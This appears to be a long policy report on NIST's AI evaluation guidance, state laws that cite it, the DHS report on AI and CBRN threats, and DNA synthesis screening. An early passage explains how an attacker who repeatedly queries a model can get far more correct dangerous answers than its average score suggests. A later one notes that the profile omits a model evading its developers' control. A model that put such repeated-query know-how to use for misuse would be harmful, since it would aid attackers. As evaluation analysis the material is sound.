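The 70% score is quite precise as a measure of benchmark accuracy. The questions are fixed, so only chance variation in the answers matters, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68.6% to 71.4%. Generalized accuracy is much less certain, since another 100 questions of the same kind could easily be harder or easier. If these 100 are a random sample, the interval runs from about 62% to 78%. Asking the system each question a hundred times would narrow the first interval, but the evaluators need more questions to narrow the second noticeably.

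If a company reported "70%, plus or minus 1.4 points", that margin would be correct for the test itself but too narrow for the subject the test covers. Keller and colleagues complain that many reports give no margin of error at all.

NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) for this work. A simple one looks like this:

*log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the system + easiness of the question*

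Log-odds are another scale for probability, on which 0 means 50%, 1 means about 73% and −1 means about 27%. The system's ability is a single fixed number. The easiness of the questions varies randomly around zero, and the analyst estimates how widely. The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random quantities.

A system's generalized accuracy can differ from its chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty. A system with an ability of 1, for example, has a 73% chance on such a question. If half the questions are easier than average by 2 and half are harder by 2, its chances are about 95% and 27%, and its generalized accuracy is 61%, 12 points lower than its chance on the average question.

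When several systems answer the same questions, a GLMM can also help show whether low scores reflect a weak system or hard questions. Jamison reports that evaluators still commonly use methods without regression, and that GLMMs can measure uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly. Analysts usually specify that question difficulty follows a bell curve, which would fit the 100-question benchmark above badly because the system always answers 60 of its questions correctly and always misses 20.

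An average can also be the wrong measure for misuse, because an attacker who can recognize a correct answer can keep asking until the system gives one. If the system gets a question right half the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. This attacker would get correct answers to about 80 of the 100 questions from a system that scores 70%. Keller and colleagues list how to distinguish best-case performance from average reliability as an open question.

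### AI 800-4 and AI 200-2

AI 800-4 is about monitoring AI systems after their release. According to NIST's summary, the agency held workshops with practitioners, systematically reviewed the research literature, and organized the findings into current practices and challenges. The document therefore seems closer to a survey of the field than a set of instructions. A company could use it to see what others do and where they struggle, but would still need AI 800-1 or something similar for a list of the monitoring records to keep.

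Monitoring after release is also relevant to the documents on testing, because without it nobody can find out how well pre-release tests predicted harm. Keller and colleagues describe such monitoring as often neglected, and ask what methods could measure a safeguard's real-world effects.

In August NIST added a more general draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own objectives, in place of a standard test. This suits a hospital or a bank choosing a product, but it helps less with comparing two companies' claims about a dangerous ability, because each company may design a different assessment.

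### The new numbers

AI 200-2 is the latest document in the table with an "AI" number. By November NIST was using a new series, Special Publication (SP) 2400. The clearest example of an old document moving to the new series is NIST's reference work on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. These attacks include corrupting the training data and extracting private information from a finished system.

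*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, is a draft numbered SP 2400-102. According to its announcement, it builds on the earlier editions, "the historical NIST AI 100-2 series". NIST (2026) describes a taxonomy that sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on attacks against agents and has a new index for them. Until NIST finishes it, the last finished edition of AI 100-2 is still the text that the agency has adopted.

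Trump's naming order of 29 September, which came between the August draft and the November ones, probably prompted the renumbering. In a notice about the new terminology, NIST states that earlier publications "have not been altered". AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 accordingly still had their old numbers in NIST's news list on 5 December 2026. Anyone searching for the agency's work now has to look under both numbering systems.

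### SP 2400-801 and the evaluation of uplift

NIST released SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) describes it as an initial public draft from CAISSI. NIST may change any part of it after comments close on 22 February 2027, so citations before then should give the version and date.

Uplift is how much a system improves a person's ability to do a task. The title does not limit the subject to dangerous tasks. When the center announced its agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, NIST wrote of measuring "workforce or productivity uplift". Keller and colleagues ask how to measure productivity gains and whether AI can help people do realistic biological laboratory research.

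The same kind of experiment can test whether an AI tool speeds up a company's staff and whether an AI system helps someone with a weapon, but mistakes have different consequences. A false positive in the first case wastes the company's money, while a false negative in the second may lead a developer to release something dangerous. Guidance meant for both uses would have to specify which mistake evaluators should guard against.

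#### Study design

Earlier in 2026, outside researchers set out the main choices in designing such a study, though NIST may choose differently. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems they had met. They argue that most evaluations compare AI systems with one another and often fail to measure what the systems do for the people who use them. An uplift study measures that directly, usually through a randomized controlled trial (RCT), in which participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the system.

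Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, adapt a framework from social science that asks whether a study is valid in four respects. Each one applies to the invented trial described earlier, in which a developer gave 60 of 120 beginners access to its new model for harmless laboratory tasks:

- *Statistical conclusion validity* is whether the data can support a claim about the effect. With 60 people in each group, they could not: the interval ran from a small loss to a large gain.
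- *Internal validity* is whether the model caused the difference. Random assignment helps, but the developer also has to check that nobody in the comparison group used the new model in secret.
- *Construct validity* is whether the task measures the ability that matters. The harmless work has to need the same skills as the dangerous work.
- *External validity* is whether the result holds for other people and conditions. Paid volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker, who also has more time.

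Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, on transparency, repeatability and verification. It addresses a weakness of the other four, which readers can judge only if the evaluators disclose enough.

#### Comparison groups

The choice of comparison group alone can change the conclusion. Suppose the developer in the invented trial adds a third group of 60 people who have the internet but no AI, and three of them succeed.

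| Comparison | Success rates | Uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model against existing AI tools | 25% and 15% | 10 points | −4 to +24 |
| New model against no AI | 25% and 5% | 20 points | +8 to +32 |

The study shows a clear effect when the new model is compared with no AI, but it cannot show that the model makes any difference compared with existing tools. A company could report only the comparison with existing tools to reassure the public, or only the comparison with no AI to impress investors.

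Both comparisons are legitimate. The first estimates the new model's marginal risk, the measure AI 800-1 used. The second shows the total effect of AI on people, even if each model added only a little to it. A study with all three groups costs more, but it would solve much of the problem with marginal risk, which is that each new model looks harmless compared with the one before.

#### Reporting

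At a minimum, a reader needs to know who the participants were, what each group could use, which version of the model they had, how many people succeeded, and how uncertain the result is. The version matters because developers update their models often, sometimes in the middle of a study. Paskov and colleagues list versioned evaluation infrastructure and standard task libraries among the solutions practitioners are developing. If two companies drew their tasks from the same library, outsiders could compare their results.

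When a study concerns weapons, publishing a detailed account of where beginners failed and which advice got them past the difficulty could help an attacker. AI 800-1 addressed this with a public summary and a fuller record for a small group. Commenters on SP 2400-801 have until February to ask NIST for a similar arrangement and for advice on which comparison groups a study should have.

### Whether SP 2400-801 replaces AI 800-1

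The number SP 2400-801 is weak evidence that the document is AI 800-1 under a new name. AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801 under the pattern that turned AI 100-2 into SP 2400-102, but NIST may instead have restarted its numbering of the center's documents from one, or given an old number to a new subject.

The label "initial public draft" also does not show whether the document is new. It seems to suggest so, because AI 800-1 had already reached its second draft, but SP 2400-102 has the same label and explicitly continues an older series.

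The titles are more informative. AI 800-1 covered managing the risk of misuse, from the first forecast of a model's abilities to public disclosure. SP 2400-801 covers evaluating uplift, which was one topic within the fourth of AI 800-1's seven objectives. The new title also closely follows that of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. When CAISI released that draft in January, it expected to write further voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation, and an uplift study is one such type.

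SP 2400-801 therefore most likely continues the work begun in AI 800-2 rather than replacing AI 800-1. As of early December 2026, this is an inference. An explicit statement from NIST that one document supersedes the other would settle the matter, as the sentence about the AI 100-2 series does for SP 2400-102. Without such a statement, there is not enough evidence to cite SP 2400-801 as the current version of the misuse guidance or to treat its release as the withdrawal of AI 800-1.

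### How much of AI 800-1 the newer documents cover

The next table compares the objectives of AI 800-1 with the six documents from 2026, judged by their titles and published descriptions.

| What AI 800-1 asks of a developer | 2026 document on the subject | Extent of the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast abilities and write threat profiles | None | None |
| Plan safeguards in advance | None | None |
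| Protect the model from theft | SP 2400-102 | Some: classifies attacks and ways to mitigate them |
| Measure the risk of misuse | AI 800-2, AI 800-3, AI 200-2, SP 2400-801 | Large: benchmarks, statistics, test design and uplift |
| Decide whether to release | None | None |
| Monitor and respond to misuse | AI 800-4 | Some: current practices and challenges |
| Disclose how it manages the risk | AI 800-2 | Some: how to report test results |

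NIST has covered measurement in much more depth than AI 800-1 did, but has not taken up most of that document's other topics. A developer could follow all six documents and produce excellent test results without having written down who might misuse its model or which safeguards each result would require.

None of the descriptions gives a level of risk that should stop a release. AI 800-2 ends with reporting, and AI 800-3 ends with the analysis of scores. The title of SP 2400-801 refers to practices for evaluating uplift, which need not include a rule for acting on the result. AI 800-1 did not set a level either, but its first draft told each company to choose one.

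Better measurement cannot replace the missing rule for deciding whether to publish a model's weights. In the hypothetical trial, the interval for uplift over existing tools includes zero and reaches 24 points. A company that publishes weights only if a study rules out an uplift of more than 10 points would keep them private, while a company that withholds weights only if a study proves some uplift would publish them.

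NIST has a reasonable defense for not setting a numerical limit on danger. How much danger the public should accept is a political question, and a measurement agency has no special authority to answer it. A limit would also be premature while evaluators cannot say how well tests before release predict harm afterward, which Keller and colleagues still list as an open question. But this defense works only if someone else sets the limit, and Congress has not done so. The companies that signed the White House Accord are due to have their own minimum standards in place three weeks before NIST stops taking comments on how to measure uplift.

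## Finished NIST guidance and the laws that cite it

NIST finished three documents from Biden's order before he left office: a profile on generative AI (AI 600-1), a guide to secure development (SP 800-218A) and a report on synthetic content (AI 100-4). It never finished AI 800-1. The profile is a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, which is older than the order. The Trump administration has told NIST to revise the framework. Legislators in Colorado and Texas wrote the framework and the profile into state laws, so NIST's revisions can change what a company has to prove in a state court.

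### The framework behind the profile

NIST released the AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, nine months before Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had called for the framework. More than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, from NIST's AI resource center. NIST also took comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

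The framework divides risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. An organization governs by setting policies and assigning responsibilities. It maps by establishing what a system is for, who will use it and whom it might affect. It then measures the risks it has found and manages them by deciding what to do about each. NIST splits every function into numbered categories and subcategories, such as Map 1.2, which concerns the mix of people on a risk team.

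NIST's framework sets no limit on risk and requires no particular test. Each organization chooses its own risk tolerance, so a bank and a chatbot company can both follow the framework while doing very different things.

According to NIST's list of AI mandates, the framework reflects principles for federal agencies that Trump set out in a December 2020 order, so it is not a purely Democratic document.

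### What the three finished documents recommend

**AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile.** A profile applies the framework to one technology or setting. In this one, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the agency describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. They range from help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and abusive sexual images to invented facts, privacy leaks, copyright, bias and energy use. Just over 200 suggested actions follow. Each has a code: GV-1.3-002, for instance, is the second action under subcategory 1.3 of "govern". Several bear directly on the most capable models:

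- set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance, and use them in "go/no-go" decisions on deployment (GV-1.3-002);
- before developing a highly capable model, write a plan for testing its CBRN and cyber capabilities and responding to the results (GV-1.3-003);
- have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable (GV-1.3-007);
- bring in national security professionals when a system may raise risks in their field (GV-2.1-004);
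- protect employees who report, on reasonable grounds, a well-substantiated danger to public safety (GV-2.1-005).

The finished profile recommends setting thresholds, a practice the AI Safety Institute had dropped from the second draft of AI 800-1. But the profile gives no method for choosing a threshold, describes most of its actions in only a sentence or two, and doesn't explain how to run the CBRN tests.

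The profile also has a large gap because NIST limited it to risks already supported by evidence in 2024 and left out what it called speculative risks from more advanced systems. Its 12 risks do not include a model evading its developers' control. A public working group concentrated on four subjects (governance, the origin of content, testing before release, and disclosure of incidents), which explains why so many of the profile's actions involve tracing the source of images or text.

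Some of the evidence is out of date. NIST cited studies in which language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offered. It limited that finding to the models of the time, which are now several generations old. The passage is still adopted guidance, but it is not evidence about models released in 2026.

**SP 800-218A, secure development.** *Secure Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation AI Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends NIST's general advice on writing secure software. Such advice is mostly about code, but an AI model can be unsafe even when its code is sound, because an attacker may have planted harmful examples in the training data. NIST therefore recommends analyzing the data for signs of poisoning, tampering, bias and homogeneity. The guide is for companies that make models, companies that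 build systems on them, and their customers.

NIST tells readers to use it with version 1.1 of the general framework. Because the instruction gives the version number, readers will still know which text Booth and colleagues meant if the agency releases another version.

**AI 100-4**, NIST's November 2024 report on synthetic content, is more a survey of techniques than a set of instructions. It covers watermarks, records attached to a file that show its origin, software that detects AI-generated material, and ways to stop models from producing sexual images of children or of real adults without consent. NIST does not present any one technique as sufficient. For example, people can strip the records from a file, and detectors make mistakes.

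All three appear to be unchanged, but the evidence is more recent for some than for others:

| Document | Finished | Latest dated evidence of its status | Revision under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | January 2023 | Resource center, 21 August 2026 | Yes |
| AI 600-1 | July 2024 | NIST's framework page, June 2026 | No sign of one |
| SP 800-218A | July 2024 | NIST's publication page, April 2026 | No sign of one |
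| AI 100-4 | November 2024 | NIST's list of finished work, January 2025 | No sign of one |

NIST did not remove the references to Biden. The introduction to AI 600-1 still cites his executive order as the reason for writing it, and the April 2026 description of SP 800-218A did too. In autumn 2026, NIST said that the new terminology had not altered earlier publications. That statement also covers AI 100-4, for which there is little other recent evidence.

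### The revision that the Action Plan ordered

Trump's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The instruction also appears at the top of NIST's online copy of the framework.

In June 2026 the framework's main page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, carried a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised". On 21 August the resource center still described a revised version as in progress. As of early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan, NIST does not appear to have published a revision or a public draft.

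NIST has meanwhile continued to add to the existing framework. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Operators who comment on that profile have not seen the next wording of the framework it supplements.

The revision could be small or large, depending on how literally NIST reads its instruction. The executive summary contains none of the three terms, so NIST could leave it unchanged under a literal reading. But NIST also writes there that AI can worsen inequitable outcomes, that responsible AI should be equitable, and that sustainability includes the environment. If NIST took the instruction to cover the underlying concerns, it would cut or rewrite all of those statements. The instruction applies more clearly to the third category under "govern", which gives priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility,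 almost in the words of the Action Plan.

NIST can remove the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" on the administration's instructions, but it can't drop bias as a subject without an act of Congress. The 2020 Act directs NIST to support standards and guidelines for testing AI training data and applications for bias, and it requires the framework to define aspects of trustworthiness that include fairness and bias.

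### What the instruction would touch in AI 600-1

The Action Plan mentions the framework but not the profile. The two are hard to revise separately, however, because NIST organized the profile by the framework's subcategories and copied their wording above each set of actions. Under Map 1.2, for example, teams should reflect demographic diversity. If NIST rewrites that subcategory in the framework, the profile will still quote the old wording, which would give NIST a practical reason to revise the profile too.

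These are the main passages of AI 600-1 that deal with the three subjects:

| Subject | In the description of the risk | In the suggested actions |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round trips by air between San Francisco and New York | Estimate energy and water use; check carbon offset programs (under Measure 2.12) |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Image generators show too few women, racial minorities and disabled people when asked for doctors, judges or chief executives | Build teams from a range of demographic groups (MP-1.2-001); check whether provenance tools work equally well for different groups (MS-1.1-003); monitor whether outputs are equitable (MS-1.1-006) |
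| Misinformation | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly pushed down the stock market | Rank the harms from misinformation, deepfakes and tampered content (MP-5.1-002); use tools that spot patterns of misinformation or manipulation (MS-1.1-002) |

NIST could deal with some of these passages by changing a few words. The section on environmental impacts discusses carbon emissions without mentioning climate change, so an editor who read the instructions literally might leave it unchanged. MP-5.1-002 mentions misinformation in the same sentence as deepfakes and sexual images made without consent. Since the Action Plan also gives NIST a role in combating synthetic media in the legal system, the agency would probably delete the word "misinformation" and keep the action.

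The material on bias is more vulnerable to change. An instruction about diversity, equity and inclusion may or may not cover a test of how a model treats older or disabled people, and officials who wanted to make the change could defend either interpretation.

The profile's descriptions of CBRN and cyber risks and its actions on thresholds, halting and whistleblowers do not depend on any of the three subjects, so a developer worried only about dangerous capabilities could lose very little from the revision. The revision could remove much of what an employer or a lender uses the profile for.

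### References to one version and to the latest version

A state law can cite a NIST document in two ways. A fixed reference, like the aviation proposal's citation of dated European directives, names one text, such as "NIST AI 600-1, July 2024", and still applies if NIST has replaced or withdrawn that text. A moving reference names "the latest version", so when NIST publishes a new edition, it replaces the old one in the state law without a vote by the legislature or a signature from the governor.

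If a statute cites a document only by title, a court has to decide which version the legislature meant. Courts in some states are also wary of references that update automatically, because a state constitution may not let legislators delegate their power to a federal agency. A judge with that concern can read an ambiguous reference as fixed to the version that existed when the law was passed, but that is much harder when the legislature has written "latest" or "most recent" into the law.

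Revoking Biden's order did not affect either kind of reference, because a state law adopts the words of a NIST document on the state's own authority, regardless of why NIST wrote them. The Texas legislature passed its law about five months after the revocation and still cited a document that Biden had ordered.

### A worked example from Texas

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP. The enrolled bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, covers anyone, based in Texas or not, who does business in the state, develops or deploys AI there, or makes a product that its residents use.

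The main prohibitions in the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) mostly depend on intent. Nobody may build or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, except for some extra sanctions on license holders. The attorney general must first give written notice, and cannot sue a company that corrects the violation within 60 days and documents how it did so.

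The penalty for a violation that a court finds impossible to cure is $80,000 to $200,000. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, which would add $60,000 to $1.2 million over thirty days.

Section 552.105(e)(2)(D) of the Texas law makes the NIST profile part of a defense. Suppose a software company sells a hiring assistant that uses generative AI to summarize and rate job applications. In March 2026, a manager secretly adds an instruction to rate applicants over 50 lower. Age is a protected characteristic under the law. Unequal ratings alone would not prove intent to discriminate, but a written instruction is strong evidence of it.

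In June the company carries out an internal review. It compares ratings by age group, sees the gap and finds the instruction. The attorney general later sues, arguing that the company cannot undo the harm to people who lost jobs. To use the defense, the company has to show that:

1. it discovered the violation;
2. it did so through an internal review process;
3. it substantially complied with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognized framework for managing AI risk.

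Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* treats compliance with the profile as a defense by itself. The statute is narrower, because it refers to NIST in a list of ways to discover a violation, in a sentence that ends with the internal review. The text is more naturally read to mean that a company that followed the profile but never noticed the manager's instruction would not escape liability, as it would under the law firm's reading.

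A federal edit matters for the third condition. As of December 2026, the July 2024 version of the profile appears to be the latest. Its action MS-1.1-006 is to continuously monitor whether outputs are equitable across groups. The hypothetical company made that kind of comparison, so it can cite the action as evidence that it complied.

A competitor with the same kind of manager and the same secret instruction might never compare results by age, and might find the instruction only by luck during a routine audit of its settings. Under the July 2024 profile, the attorney general could object that the competitor skipped an important action on bias and so did not substantially comply. If NIST had published a new profile without that action before the audit, the objection would be much weaker. The competitor would then have a stronger defense only because NIST removed the action, since its own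 conduct and the Texas statute would be the same.

An edit could also work against companies. If NIST added twenty actions on AI agents, a company that substantially complied the day before publication might no longer do so the day after, and the Texas law has no transition period.

Several other points are unclear:

- **Which date counts.** The violation, its discovery and the trial may fall in different years, and the statute does not tie "most recent" to any of them.
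- **Whether a draft counts.** NIST also publishes its public drafts. A court would probably require a final version, but the Texas law does not.
- **What happens if the title changes.** Texas quotes the profile's title in full. If NIST reissued it as guidance on "generative SI" in the SP 2400 series, the parties would have to argue about whether it was the same document.
- **How much compliance is "substantial".** NIST wrote just over 200 suggestions, told readers that not all of them apply to everyone, and made none of them compulsory. Nobody has set a pass mark.

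The Texas legislature could settle these questions, but it holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Unless the governor called a special session, January 2027 was the earliest it could respond to a federal change made in 2026.

Still, the effect of any one edit should be modest. A company can rely on another recognized framework, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that NIST cannot change. The statute also protects a company that discovers a violation through adversarial testing, whether or not it follows NIST, and presumes that companies used reasonable care until someone proves otherwise. A cautious company would keep a dated copy of the profile it followed and record which actions it took and why it omitted the rest.

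### Colorado and California

Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, gave NIST a bigger role. The act aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Companies that used such systems had to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of the latest version of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognized framework at least as strict as the act. The act also offered a defense to companies that found and corrected their own violations, and complying with the latest version of NIST's framework was one way to meet part of it.

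That wording made the act more vulnerable to changes under the Action Plan than the Texas law is. The act named the framework itself, which NIST is revising, while the Texas law names the profile, which NIST has not announced plans to change. The act also used the framework to define a duty as well as a defense. A federal revision meant to remove diversity, equity and inclusion would therefore have helped define reasonable conduct under a state law against discrimination. The act's other duties would have remained, and its requirement that alternative frameworks be at least as strict did not clearly apply to NIST's own framework.

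In August 2025 Colorado amended the act to postpone its starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording illustrates a moving reference well, but it may not reflect what Colorado requires in December 2026, so a company with duties there needs the current code.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced AI models and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but the law does not name a NIST document for this purpose.

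The developer therefore chooses which guidance its published framework cites. If it commits to the July 2024 edition of AI 600-1, a later federal edit does not change that commitment, whereas a commitment to "current NIST guidance" changes whenever NIST revises the guidance. But a developer can also choose undemanding standards, or describe its use of them so vaguely that an outsider cannot tell whether it has met its commitment.

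| | Texas, law in effect since January 2026 | Colorado, wording of 2024 | California SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Generative AI Profile | AI Risk Management Framework | None named |
| Version | Most recent | Latest | The developer's choice |
| What depends on it | Part of a defense | A duty and part of a defense | The content of the developer's own framework |
| Alternatives | Other recognized frameworks | ISO/IEC 42001 and other recognized frameworks | Any national or international standard |
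| Effect of a NIST edit | Can change the defense | Could have changed both | None, unless the developer refers to current guidance |

Under SB 53, California's emergency services office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers can follow to meet the state's duty to report serious safety incidents. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and the office must cancel the designation if that stops being true. If the federal text were weakened, developers could do less until the office acted, but a state official would be responsible for noticing the change.

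California also borrowed from Biden's order without referring to it. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as the order's now-lapsed interim threshold for general models. California's threshold is written into state law, so NIST and the president cannot change it, although Congress could override it with a federal law.

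## Government guidance on AI and chemical, biological and nuclear threats

California wrote a number from Biden's order into state law, but the order's provisions on CBRN weapons had no such protection. Those provisions led to two main documents: a 2024 DHS report on how AI could help an attacker, which the department does not appear to have updated, and a White House framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. When Trump took office, the framework was three months from becoming a condition of federal research grants. His administration did not replace it until November 2026.

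### The DHS report of 2024

Section 4.4 of the order required DHS to write the report within 180 days and to consult the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, academics and outside model evaluators. DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office, headed by Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan, was responsible for the report.

DHS announced the finished report in April 2024 and sent readers to a fact sheet. The full text came out in late June. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that the release followed apparent suggestions from presidential advisers.

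FedScoop describes the report as focused on chemical and biological threats, although its title also covers radiological and nuclear threats. The Energy Department was responsible for developing tests for nuclear threats.

The report's main conclusion is that AI could make attacks easier to attempt. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the report's warning that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by improving attackers' ability to conceive and carry out a CBRN attack. The quoted passage is cautious and gives neither a probability nor a date. Callahan was firmer in an interview for GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, saying that AI is going to lower barriers to entry for all actors, including malign ones. She also said that the report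 was meant to balance containing the risk with encouraging chemical and biological innovation.

Even if Callahan is right about the barriers, attacks may not become much more likely, because someone with better advice still needs materials, equipment and time. A month later, NIST's Generative AI Profile cited studies finding that models at the time gave attackers little help, which was another reason for caution about predicting more attacks.

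Accounts in MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, and CDO Magazine describe these recommendations, among others:

- include AI in the regular sharing of intelligence on CBRN threats, among federal agencies and with state, local, tribal and territorial officials;
- have a designated federal body teach policymakers, scientists and the public what AI can do and what risks it brings;
- consider AI in every phase of planning against terrorism with weapons of mass destruction;
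- adopt guardrails against reverse engineering, loss and leakage;
- use AI to design and test protective equipment, vaccines and other countermeasures.

Biden had asked how to regulate or oversee dangerous models, but most of these recommendations are tasks for the government itself. FedScoop presents the advice on AI safety as building on companies' existing voluntary pledges. None of the five recommendations specifies a test that a model must pass before release. DHS had seen the need for a common method, but NIST was responsible for writing one.

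### What happened to its authors

The order required DHS to produce only one CBRN report, unlike the yearly infrastructure assessments. A second edition was therefore up to the CWMD Office, which was soon at risk of being closed.

DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office dated from 2018, when two older offices merged. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* reports that it had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, and that Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal of authorization it needed from Congress in 2023. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was then on the verge of closing the office. Callahan, who had left in 2025, argued against closure in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. In February 2026, Representative Andy Ogles introduced a bill to set the office's expiry date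 at 28 February 2027, according to Congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026).

The office did not last that long. Coyle (2026) reported on 19 May 2026, in a chemical security blog post titled *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, that the office no longer existed and that DHS had dispersed its functions, money and staff. Coyle was following up a post by the office's former training manager, whose group had moved to the disaster agency FEMA, and traced the change to instructions in the department's fiscal year 2026 spending law. This is one commentator's account, but it identifies the law and a member of staff.

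According to Coyle, the radiation detectors and the people who operate them belong with Customs and Border Protection, and moving the training to FEMA could also make sense. He objects that a civil-service coordinator now oversees the scattered work instead of an assistant secretary, because he expects the work to have much less influence in the department. The US Code still provides for an office under an assistant secretary, so Coyle wants Congress to rewrite that section and say what it expects DHS to do.

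Coyle does not mention the office's work on AI in the post, so it is unclear which part of DHS, if any, is now responsible for the 2024 report. A researcher can still cite the report as the department's judgment in April 2024, but it is poor evidence about models released since then. Saving a copy is wise because the office that would have maintained the report is gone.

DHS's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board disappeared sooner. The CBRN report had recommended using the board to share information and establish good practice. In November 2024 DHS published a framework for critical infrastructure, developed with the board, that suggested voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the requirement for DHS to keep the board, and in the same week the department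 ended all memberships of its advisory committees.

Infrastructure operators can still use the framework as advice, but the board will probably not revise it. New federal advice on the subject is more likely to come from NIST's planned infrastructure profile.

### How a supplier checks an order for DNA

Screening synthetic DNA directly affects far more people, because laboratories routinely order DNA and RNA (the two main nucleic acids). A dangerous sequence designed with AI is only a computer file, which cannot infect anyone. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard synthesis as the key chokepoint, because it turns digital information into genetic material.

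Concern about these orders predates today's AI models. In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the purchase adequately. Suppliers began to screen their orders in the late 2000s, and several of the largest formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history of the subject, describes the IGSC's procedure and the government guidance that followed. A typical check goes like this:

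1. The supplier confirms who the customer is, compares the name with government lists of prohibited customers, and looks for warning signs. The customer's stated purpose may not fit their job, for example, or the payment or shipping arrangements may be unusual.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of genetic material from dangerous organisms. A match that could matter is called a sequence of concern.
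3. A human expert looks at any match and accepts the order, asks for more information about the customer, or rejects it.
4. Before supplying a sequence of concern, the supplier confirms that the customer has a legitimate use for it, usually by checking the customer's institution and research.
5. If the supplier still has doubts, it contacts the FBI. It keeps a record of the order and of the checks.

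If a university vaccine laboratory orders part of a gene from a regulated virus, the screening software flags the order, but it goes ahead after an expert sees that the laboratory has published on that virus. If a customer with no institution and no explanation places the same order, the supplier should refuse it. Software alone is not enough because the same sequence can lead to different decisions depending on the customer. In 2009, two large manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper check without human review, but withdrew it within months after others criticized it as less effective.

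Screening relies on expert review, which is expensive and has not become cheaper even though DNA now costs much less to make. Screening therefore takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs, and a company that skips it can undercut its competitors. Suppliers told the government in 2020 that an official database of dangerous sequences would be one of the best ways to cut the cost, and that companies screened differently because there wasn't one.

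The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first issued screening guidance in 2010. It was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research organization, found that most suppliers complied anyway. It also noted that federal grantees and contractors bought a large share of the DNA, so requiring them to use suppliers that screened would give the others a strong reason to start. HHS updated its guidance in October 2023, the month Biden signed his order, and extended it from double-stranded DNA to other nucleic acids, but kept it voluntary.

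### The 2024 framework

Biden's order put the idea of using federal purchasing power into practice. The White House announced OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to manage the risks of AI while benefiting from it in biology. OSTP issued the framework in April and revised it that September.

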